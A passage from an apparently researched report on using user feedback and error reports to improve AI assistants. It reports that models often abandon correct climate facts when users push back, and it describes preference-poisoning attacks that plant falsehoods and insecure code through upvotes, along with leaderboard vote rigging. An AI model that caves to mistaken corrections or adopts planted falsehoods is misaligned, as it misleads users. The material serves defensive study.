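The two methods can give opposite results. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on the flagged set but seemed to fabricate facts more often in representative conversations. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms that may have affected the two models differently. That is plausible, since a model can seem to have invented a name when the real one has been removed. But the apparent increase is a reason not to assume that progress on reported errors carries over to all errors.

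OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives an error rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test is separate from the flagged set, though the two are easy to confuse. It probably measures false claims about what the model can do, rather than errors that users reported, because OpenAI lists it under alignment and the figures match its statement that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities.

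Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed the 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of this test, not even the number of items. OpenAI's description of the flagged set also omits the number of conversations, which matters a lot when differences are small. If 40% of GPT-5.4's answers contained an error, a 3% improvement would be a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 26,000 answers from each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same questions.

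### What a correct report adds

Error reports can help repair answers as well as choose test questions for a flagged set. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much they help with repairs when the user is right. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from o3, a strong OpenAI model. Another model planted an error in each answer by swapping a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. It also wrote a short complaint of the kind a user might type.

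Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without the complaint. The large one was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the small one was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. A stronger Google model judged whether the planted error had gone. The researchers also tried vaguer complaints on a smaller sample:

| Complaint | Errors repaired by the large model | By the small model |
|---|---|---|
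| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(For the small model, the paper's text gives 42.7% without a complaint and 77.9% with a full one. The figures in this table fit the overall range of improvement that the researchers report.)

The large model repaired most of the errors when the researchers asked it only to improve the answer, so much of a report's value may come from prompting the model to look again. But when a complaint explained the fix, the model corrected about two-thirds of the errors it would otherwise have missed, compared with about a quarter when the complaint said only "wrong", which is about as informative as a thumbs-down.

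Vague complaints may not always help. In one subgroup of about a hundred questions, the large model repaired swapped causes and effects slightly less often when told only that the answer was wrong (79.6%) than when told nothing (84.8%), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. With the complaint, the large model's repair rate rose from 70% to 89%, and the small model's rose from 26% to 53%. These gains are bigger than the large model's gains on planted errors, but the evidence for them is much weaker because human checks of a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with the judge less on real complaints (kappa 0.24) than on planted errors (kappa 0.81).

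For real complaints, the judge decided whether the new answer did what the user had asked, without knowing whether the user was right. A model could therefore get credit for a repair by accepting a false correction. A model that had read the complaint also had an advantage in satisfying it. The planted errors are better evidence of whether a model corrects factual errors, because the researchers knew that each complaint was right.

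### AI judges can miss the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the stronger Google model choose the better of two improved answers, one written with the complaint and one without. This time, the judge didn't see the complaint. The researchers looked at cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, so the judge should always have chosen it:

| Type of problem | Judge chose the repaired answer, large model | Small model |
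|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 54.6% | 80.8% |
| Real complaint | 34.0% | 54.0% |

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when the two answers also differed in other ways. Models that had no complaint to work from tended to improve an answer's style, and the judge seems to have favoured the better style.

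To test this, the researchers had the large model polish an answer and then repair it using the complaint. They compared the result with an answer the model had improved twice without the complaint. In the 123 cases where only the version with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose that version just 34.2% of the time.

Judges also did worse on errors that they would have struggled to fix. Gemini 3 Flash, judging the small model's answers, chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it would have needed the complaint. A developer who uses a model to check error reports should therefore expect it to be least reliable on reports that contain information it lacks.

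When Liu and colleagues tested complaints from chat logs, a reward model usually scored answers written without the complaint higher than answers written with it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern after removing complaints that their sorting model classified as personal, so part of the earlier result was probably due to the reward model failing to recognise good repairs.

Human judges aren't an easy replacement. The researchers tried having people compare the pairs of improved answers and found it too difficult, because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. Checking one disputed statement is much easier than comparing two whole answers, so a developer should ask the human or model checker about that statement specifically.

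### How many reports are right

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published the share of their users' error reports that turned out to be correct. The finding that about half of complaints in conversation apply to every user doesn't measure this share. It covers all negative feedback, including rephrased requests and questions about whether the assistant was sure, and a complaint that applies to every user can still be wrong.

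Evidence from other settings suggests the share of error reports that are correct could be fairly low. Bilingual experts agreed with fewer than half of the eBay shoppers' star ratings, and people who overruled the model in the trivia experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were usually wrong. But star ratings aren't error reports, and the trivia questions were unusually hard. Someone who takes the trouble to write that a bridge opened in 1932 probably has a better reason for complaining than someone who clicks one star.

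A developer can measure the share directly by checking a random sample of reports. With 400 reports, the estimate would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Separate estimates for different subjects, and for reports with and without a source, would also be useful.

In the earlier invented example, users pressed the "factually wrong" button on 200 wrong answers and 190 right ones. A developer who accepted every report would fix 200 errors and introduce up to 190 new ones. Suppose a checker judges 95% of reports correctly, whether the user was right or wrong. The checker accepts 190 of the correct reports and about ten of the mistaken ones, which raises precision from 51% to 95%. It also rejects the other ten correct reports, so those errors remain.

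### Accepting a wrong correction

Assistants are poor at checking error reports during a conversation. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages and found that the best ones often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed.

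In a test of 15 AI models, the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). Repeated challenges from users lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). All 15 eventually adopted a user's mistaken view. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean every model changed every answer, and that the result isn't a failure rate for everyday conversations.

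The users were wrong in this test but always right in the test with planted errors. Real users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so a very rough calculation can combine the two results. Suppose a correct complaint raises a strong model's accuracy by 9 points and a mistaken one lowers it by 33. Acting on unchecked complaints would then help overall only if at least 79% were correct. For the small model, which gained about 32 points from correct complaints, the break-even point would be 51%. The tests used different models and questions, and the true thresholds are likely to be lower because a single mistaken complaint probably does less damage than repeated pressure. Still, the comparison suggests that the better a model already is, the more it matters to check complaints before acting on them.

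An assistant's apology is poor evidence that the user was right, so developers can't treat the many exchanges in chat logs where a user objects and the assistant admits a mistake as confirmed errors. If an assistant eventually gives in to everyone who objects, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether the user is right or wrong. A developer can check better by asking the model the disputed question in a new conversation, without the user's objection, and comparing the answer with an independent source.

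The damage from a wrong correction depends on where it ends up. If the assistant gives in during one chat, one person leaves with a false belief, which they usually held already. If the developer trains the model on the correction, everyone who asks the same question may get the false answer. Popular misconceptions are especially risky because many people will send the same mistaken report. (A developer could give more weight to people whose past reports were right, but a reliable reporter can share a popular misconception too.)

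### From a report to a repair

A sensible procedure is to verify the report, find the cause, choose a repair and test whether it worked. Suppose a user reports that an assistant gave the wrong opening year for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The checker should first reduce the complaint to one statement, "the bridge opened in 1942", and look it up in a source that the assistant didn't use. Many reports won't get a simple verdict of right or wrong, because the fact may have changed since the assistant answered, good sources may disagree, or the question may have had two reasonable meanings.

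The checker should then ask the model the same question several times in new conversations. If the model answers 1942 every time, the error is systematic. If the error doesn't reappear, the report may still have been correct, because a model that makes a mistake 2% of the time has only a one-in-three chance of making it at least once in 20 attempts.

Running the question with and without web search helps to find the cause, which determines the best repair:

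| What the checker finds | Probable cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The answer matches a cited page, and the page is wrong | Bad source | Filter the source or rank it lower |
| A good page exists, but the search returned an old or irrelevant one | Retrieval | Improve the search |
| The cited page is right, but the answer isn't | Misreading | Train the model to follow its sources |
| The error appears only without search | The model's own knowledge | Search for such questions, or train the model |
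| The answer is right for another meaning of the question | Unclear question | Have the assistant ask, or state its assumption |

When either would work, fixing a source or the search is usually better than training the model, because it is quicker and easier to reverse if the correction is wrong. It can also fix more than one answer, since a website with the wrong year for one bridge may have wrong years for others. Training makes more sense when many verified reports have the same cause, such as a tendency to invent quotations.

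No developer can investigate every report, so developers have to choose which to investigate first. Estimates of how many people receive the wrong answer and how much harm it could do are a better guide than the number of reports, which favours errors that are easy to notice and groups of users who report a lot. A wrong drug dose that reaches 50 people should probably be investigated before a wrong date for a bridge that reaches 5,000.

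After the repair, the developer has to test the answer more than once. If the repair did nothing, a model that made the error 30% of the time would still pass a single test 70% of the time, but it would pass ten in a row only about 3% of the time. The tests should include rewordings of the question, other languages, and similar questions that the model used to get right, such as when other bridges opened.

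The verified report can then go into the flagged set, along with the correct answer, the source and the date of the check. The date matters because some answers change. A question about when a bridge opened can stay in the set indefinitely, but one about the world's longest bridge needs checking again whenever a longer one is built.

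## Dishonest and coordinated feedback

Most of the users described so far reported what they believed, even when they were wrong, but some users give dishonest feedback. Suppose an assistant correctly says that a sleeping pill can cause memory loss. A prankster might vote the answer down for fun. The manufacturer might report it as false because it hurts sales, or coordinate a thousand accounts to send the same report. A user who sincerely thinks the answer slightly overstates the risk might call it completely false, hoping that a stronger complaint will have more influence.

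These motives call for different defences. Pranksters tend to misbehave on many subjects, so their other votes can expose them, while someone with a commercial or political interest may vote honestly about everything else. A campaign imitates the independent agreement that developers look for when they count reports. Exaggerators are usually honest about which side they are on, so combining votes in a way that makes exaggeration pointless is better than discarding their votes, which would waste information.

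### Telling helpers from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) studied systems that learn from users when some of those users deliberately mislead them. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users deliberately taught to behave badly in 2016. They simulated a small system that learned from users which messages were offensive. It misjudged 4% of new messages when every user was honest, and 31% when half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

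The researchers looked for trolls by training a model on part of the data, having it predict the labels in the rest, and checking for disagreements. Removing suspicious labels individually cut the error rate to 19%. Removing users who disagreed with the model too often, and then any suspicious labels from the remaining users, cut it to 12%. Perfect knowledge of who was lying would have cut it to 8%. Only 54% of the labels that the second method removed were false, so it also discarded a lot of honest feedback.

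The filters failed against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only offensive messages without obvious swear words and always marked them as safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21%, and most of the filters raised it to between 28% and 38%. This is probably because nobody else had labelled such messages correctly, so there was nothing to compare the false labels with. The same could happen with an obscure fact if the only people who vote on it want to change it.

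In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations between real users and BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if an automatic classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages as unsafe. Just over a quarter of the conversations met this threshold.

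Users' likes were informative even in adversarial conversations, though somewhat less so than in ordinary ones. Paid crowdworkers judged 80.9% of the chatbot messages that users had liked in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 76.6% of messages with no vote. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Many people who insult a chatbot apparently still rate it honestly.

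Removing the votes of suspicious users made little difference. A reward model trained on all the users' votes agreed with the crowdworkers 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on the crowdworkers' own judgements reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels, though part of that advantage comes from testing it against other crowdworkers' judgements. Honest disagreement and carelessness seem to have been bigger problems than trolling. When users gave a thumbs-down and chose a reason, the crowdworkers agreed only about half the time that the message was bad.

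### Planting a false fact with votes

Users can vote on an assistant's answers but can't write them, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this restriction offers little protection against a user who wants the assistant to repeat a particular falsehood. An attacker can phrase a request so that the model sometimes produces the false statement, then vote up the answers that contain it. If the developer trains on those votes, the model can become more likely to choose the falsehood in response to an ordinary question.

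The researchers, most of them at MIT, tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained the model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 (10%) from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset. One test rewarded made-up facts, such as that an animal called a "wag" lives in the jungles of Africa. Another rewarded invented financial headlines, and a third rewarded computer code with a security flaw.

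| What the attacker rewarded | Chosen in multiple-choice questions | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that kind of test wouldn't have noticed the attack.

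Adding honest votes didn't help much either. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while votes on other subjects don't counteract them. If so, the number of malicious votes matters more than their share of the total, and having many users protects a system less than it seems to. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker may need to add a large set of false comparisons.

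The open-ended results are the most important limitation, because people usually ask an assistant what a wag is rather than choose between two statements about wags. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the model went back to its original answers, even in tests where 40% of 5,000 training examples were malicious. With 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to encourage, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. A second training method had a much smaller effect, at 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended ones, although the researchers describe the results as comparable.

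The experiment also left out protections that a company might have, such as filtering votes or checking for hundreds of similar conversations that all promote one claim. The researchers tried only the first step on GPT-5, a leading commercial model at the time. It produced the unwanted statement in 43% of attempts, but they couldn't train it on the resulting votes.

Hillel and colleagues don't name any deployed assistant that someone has altered this way, and there doesn't seem to be a publicly documented case. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company can't report a change it hasn't noticed. Tay is the closest precedent, but its users taught it through their messages rather than by voting.

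### Flagging in one's own interest

People can distort a reporting system without lying, by reporting some true problems and ignoring others. In the experiments in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), participants read mock social media comments and flagged those they would normally report as offensive. They were more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own group. Supporters of a political party might similarly report an AI assistant's false statements when they hurt the party but not when they flatter it. Checking each report would reveal nothing wrong, but the assistant's remaining errors would increasingly favour that party.

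Some social media users also vote against corrections they know to be good. X's Community Notes lets users write corrections to misleading posts and publishes those that raters from opposed groups find helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite reports of politically motivated down-rating. To estimate the damage it could do, they ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters.

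The system published only unhelpful notes when about 12% of the raters consistently voted down notes that they recognised as helpful. The raters didn't have to coordinate. X's software removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, and this worked well while there were few dishonest raters. Beyond about 12%, their votes began to change the verdicts, so the software no longer flagged them as unusual.

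It seems unlikely that 12% of all raters would oppose every good correction. On a single subject, however, a much larger share of the people who bother to vote may have a stake in it. Few users will ever report an answer about a minor company's products, and several of those who do might work for the company or its competitors. (The system was also cautious to begin with. In simulations with the full set of raters, it left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when everyone was honest.)

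### Rigging a public ranking

The best measurements of what a coordinated campaign would need come from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted, which should prevent people from voting for a favourite. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, found that a simple program could recognise a chosen model from the words in its responses, with over 95% accuracy for most models. An attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared.

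The researchers simulated such attacks offline, using real voting records. The attacker needed surprisingly few votes but a lot of conversations, because Arena picks the models at random and the chosen one rarely comes up:

| Change in rank | False votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a model's rank by also voting in contests that don't include it. Arena calculates all the models' strengths together, so a vote can affect models outside the contest. If model B is just ahead of model A, a vote for C over B lowers B's strength and may let A overtake it. In simulations that added rigged votes to about 1.7 million existing ones, a few hundred could improve a model's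 rank. With 20,000, target models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in contests that included the target. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the gain was three to five places.

Even when votes are honest, a ranking can depend on very few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank highest.

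Both rigging studies tested defences, and none of them stopped a careful attacker:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend users who cast the same vote many times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack, but random votes get around it |
| Look for users whose votes differ from the usual pattern | Caught careless attackers, but missed those who copied the public ranking in other contests |
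| Publish a slightly wrong ranking, to catch people who copy it | Caught more attackers, but misinformed everyone else |
| Discard votes that contradict the models' past results | Still left a gain of six or seven places |

Discarding surprising votes also removes some honest ones, which may be the first sign that a model has improved or got worse.

Making the attack more expensive looks more promising. The Google-led team estimated that rigging an undefended ranking would cost about $440, nearly all of it to build the program that recognises the model. If Arena refused to count repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20. Moving from fifth place to first would then cost about $7,000 if every vote needed a new prompt, and about $450,000 if every conversation did. Requiring people to log in, limiting votes per account, and adding tests that are hard for bots also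 raise the cost. Arena already had some of these protections and was adding others. It said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

Rigging the thumbs ratings inside ChatGPT or Claude would be easier in one respect, because users know which company's assistant they are rating. But attackers would have no public ranking where they could check whether their votes were having any effect.

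### Exaggeration, means and medians

Sincere users can distort a result too, if the method for combining their ratings rewards exaggeration. Suppose three people rate the reliability of a claim from 1 to 10, and their honest ratings are 4, 5 and 9. If the system takes the mean, the result is 6. The person whose honest rating is 4 can lower the result to 5 by reporting 1. The person whose honest rating is 9 then has a reason to report 10, and the ratings soon reflect how much people are willing to exaggerate.

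Now suppose the system takes the median, the middle rating, which is 5. If the first person reports 1 instead of 4, the median is still 5. They could change it only by reporting more than 5, which would move it further from what they believe. Likewise, the person who believes the rating should be 9 could change the median only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from 9. The person in the middle already has the result they want. A method is called strategy-proof if, like the median here, it gives nobody a result they like better for misreporting their view.

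The median ignores how far away the other ratings are, which can make it less accurate. If the person who said 9 is an expert and the right answer is 9, the median of 5 is further from the truth than the mean of 6. The median also doesn't protect against fake accounts. If the first person uses two more accounts to rate the claim 1, the ratings become 1, 1, 4, 5 and 9, and the median falls to 4, the result that person wanted.

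Users can exaggerate less with a thumbs rating because it has only two values. But a user can still vote down an acceptable answer to send a message, or vote far more often than other people.

### What strategy-proof training gives up

A model's behaviour has many more dimensions than a score from 1 to 10, which makes strategy-proofness much harder. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied training in which several people compare answers and each wants the model to suit them. They proved that one strategic person can ruin the result of an existing method, which estimates everyone's preferences and maximises their total satisfaction. That person pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody, and the method gives up what everyone else wants in order to provide it.

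They also proved a limit on strategy-proof methods, which prevent this completely. Without further assumptions, any such method with *k* people achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

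Their compromise is to estimate each person's preferences separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the model's behaviour cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. This is only approximately strategy-proof. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour, the limits are:

most that a person can gain by lying ≈ √(*d*/*n*)

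most that the group can lose ≈ √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, and *k* is again the number of people. If everyone makes four times as many comparisons, the most a person can gain by lying is cut in half. The first part of the group's loss comes from using the median instead of the mean and shrinks as more people take part. The second part comes from errors in the estimates and grows with the number of people. If there were ten times as many people, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

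The method suits a small team of paid raters much better than the public, since most users of an assistant rate very few answers. It also assumes that a developer can adjust every feature independently, but in practice a more cautious answer is often longer too.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examined simpler methods in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. One holds a separate vote on each question, and another lets a randomly chosen person decide. Both are strategy-proof, because a person can only say which answer they prefer, not how strongly. But this also means that strong preferences count no more than weak ones. Suppose 95 of 100 users would slightly prefer an answer about a drug without its long warning, and the other five need the warning to avoid serious harm. A majority vote would remove the warning, and a randomly chosen user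 would remove it 95% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how badly the random method can do in cases like this. But when they applied it to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, accidents involving self-driving cars and AI answers, it lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit. Those data didn't contain the extreme pattern in which a few people have very strong preferences and the majority is mildly opposed.

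They also proved that ordinary training on pooled comparisons can already be strategy-proof, because under certain conditions it works like a separate vote on each question. These conditions require people to choose consistently and the training questions to resemble those users later ask, and real training often won't meet them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result in which annotators can gain by misreporting when the reward model lacks information about relevant differences between them.

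All of these proofs measure how well a model satisfies the people who gave feedback, not how often it is right.

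## Methods for combining many ratings and reports

Strategy-proof rules remove the reward for exaggerating, but a crowd of honest people can still be wrong. Combined ratings have four main faults, and no method of combining votes repairs all of them. Votes contain noise, meaning random mistakes that differ from person to person. Raters may share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers. The people who respond may differ from those who stay silent. Some people may also try to manipulate the result.

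Most methods also need several opinions about the same claim. These are harder to collect for an AI assistant's answers than for a news article, because most answers go to one person, who usually doesn't rate them. A developer would first have to group answers that make the same claim, such as that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1942, and then pool the ratings of those answers.

### Averaging and correlated errors

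The simplest method is to take the average. If raters make independent mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out. If their mistakes are correlated, the benefit of adding raters soon runs out. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. Then *n* raters are only as good as a smaller number of independent ones:

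effective number of raters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between raters' errors is 0.05, 10 raters are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, 100 to about 17, and 1,000 to just under 20. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, so a million raters are hardly better than a thousand. A correlation this small could easily arise if some raters had read the same unreliable website or learned the same mistake at school. A developer can't measure the correlation from the votes alone, because doing so requires knowing which votes were errors.

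In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, a random person's rating of a correct chatbot answer would be higher than another random person's rating of an incorrect one about 55% of the time. By a rough calculation, averaging 26 independent ratings of each answer would raise this to about 74%. If the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.05, it could not rise above about 71%, however many raters were added.

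Adding more votes doesn't correct a bias that everyone shares. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if each voter is independently right more than half the time. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a popular misconception, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

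### Lay crowds against professional fact-checkers

Averaging can work surprisingly well under good conditions. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,128 American laypeople with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring ones that were popular, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be misleading. The fact-checkers could spend up to half an hour researching each article, while the laypeople read only the headline and opening and took about 36 seconds per article.

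The researchers averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups of laypeople. When the laypeople could see who had published the article, the average rating of eight people had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average rating of 22 people had a correlation of 0.66. The fact-checkers' individual ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other.

This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings. By a standard correction, a correlation of 0.66 with the average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. The crowd was therefore nearly as good as another professional, even though its members did no research.

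Crowds of 26 rated a true article above an untrue one 86% of the time, and larger crowds did barely better. Correlated errors among the raters could explain this limit, but so could disagreement among the fact-checkers, who were unanimous on only 49% of the articles. On those articles, the crowds rated the true article higher 90% to 92% of the time.

Keeping only the more politically knowledgeable half of the laypeople roughly halved the number needed to agree with the fact-checkers as much as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. It didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, since many of the less knowledgeable raters' mistakes cancelled out.

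Thumbs ratings lack several advantages that these crowds had. Allen and colleagues asked specifically about accuracy and chose at random which articles each person rated, so people with a grudge couldn't target particular articles. They warn that systems in which people choose what to rate could be more vulnerable to coordinated attacks. Misleading headlines also often come with clues, such as an implausible claim or a disreputable publisher, while a wrong date in an AI answer may look just like a right one. The study is therefore better evidence for asking people to check claims than for counting the ratings users choose to give.

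### Weighting raters by reliability

An average gives a specialist and a guesser the same influence. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing any of the right answers. When the only labels are "right" and "wrong", the model describes each rater with two numbers: the chance that they flag a wrong answer and the chance that they flag a right one. It assumes that, once the truth is fixed, one rater's label has no bearing on another's, so their probabilities multiply:

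P(all labels, given the truth) = P(first rater's label, given the truth) × P(second rater's label, given the truth) × …

If a rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, this amounts to giving their vote a weight equal to their log odds of being right:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first outvotes the other two. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the first rater has an 80% chance of being correct when the other two both disagree with the first. It would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the first.

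The raters' accuracies are unknown at the start, so the method alternates between estimating them and estimating the correct labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of people's facial expressions, describes the steps. The method first guesses the correct label for each item from everyone's votes. It then compares each rater's votes with those guesses to estimate the rater's error rates, and uses the error rates to make better guesses. It repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping rule, typically when the results settle.

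*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved that this method's error rate is exponentially small when its assumptions hold, though the paper's comparison with majority voting found pitfalls as well as advantages. The method assumes that raters make independent errors. It also assumes, as *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) states, that a rater's error rate is the same for every item of a given class. A nurse who judges claims about drug doses well but claims about bridges poorly would violate this second assumption.

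The method fails badly when most raters make the same mistakes. Suppose five people check 100 answers. Three rely on the same website, so they always agree with each other, and they are wrong about 30 answers. The other two are specialists who judge independently and are right 95% of the time.

The three are always in the majority, so the first estimate of the correct labels matches theirs exactly. They now appear perfect, while the specialists appear to be right only 68% of the time. The next round gives the three even more influence, and nothing changes after that. The method ends with 30 wrong labels and assigns them complete confidence. A simple majority vote would have produced the same 30 mistakes, but the developer would have seen that many of the votes were three to two.

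A few known answers can prevent this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, and started the estimation from 400 items that people had labelled. In the invented example, known answers would show that the three are right 70% of the time and the specialists 95%. Each of the three would then have a weight of 0.85 and each specialist 2.94, so the specialists together would outvote the three by 5.9 to 2.5.

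### Agreement across opposed groups

X's Community Notes deals with one kind of shared bias by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system, introduced the algorithm. It predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall level of ratings is *μ*, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ, both on a scale the algorithm derives from who tends to agree with whom. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the part of the note's helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain.

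The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. To be published, a note must have an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet some other conditions. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a score of −0.08 or lower marks a note as not helpful. Notes in between are labeled "Needs More Ratings".

In an invented example, *μ* is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1, and ten have a viewpoint of −1. The larger group gives each of two notes an average rating of 0.9. The smaller group gives the first note an average rating of 0.1 and the second 0.9.

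| | Average of all ratings | Viewpoint, *f*ₙ | Helpfulness, *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second note | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |

An ordinary average barely separates the notes, but only the second reaches the threshold for publication.

In practice, the second note would need slightly better ratings, because the algorithm pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this has the same effect as adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. To reach a score of 0.40, a note with ten ratings needs an average of 0.76 after subtracting the effects of generosity and viewpoint, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. This protects against flukes and small campaigns, but it also delays good notes.

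The method assumes that claims are usually accurate when opposed groups agree on them. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, doubts that this holds in countries with organised disinformation networks. It also warns that a single scale of disagreement can miss divisions of ethnicity, religion or language, so a misleading note that suits several majority groups could pass. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps to one scale "to avoid overfitting", meaning that extra scales might fit random patterns in the votes.

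For an AI developer, this method would be most useful when each political side reports only the errors that hurt it. It would do little to correct a wrong opening date for a bridge, because people on both sides are equally likely not to know the date and may be equally impressed by a confident answer. The scale could also capture differences other than politics. In ratings of AI answers, it might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, and removing that difference in taste could make the remaining score more informative. No published study seems to have tested this on a deployed assistant's ratings.

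### How accurate, complete and fast the notes are

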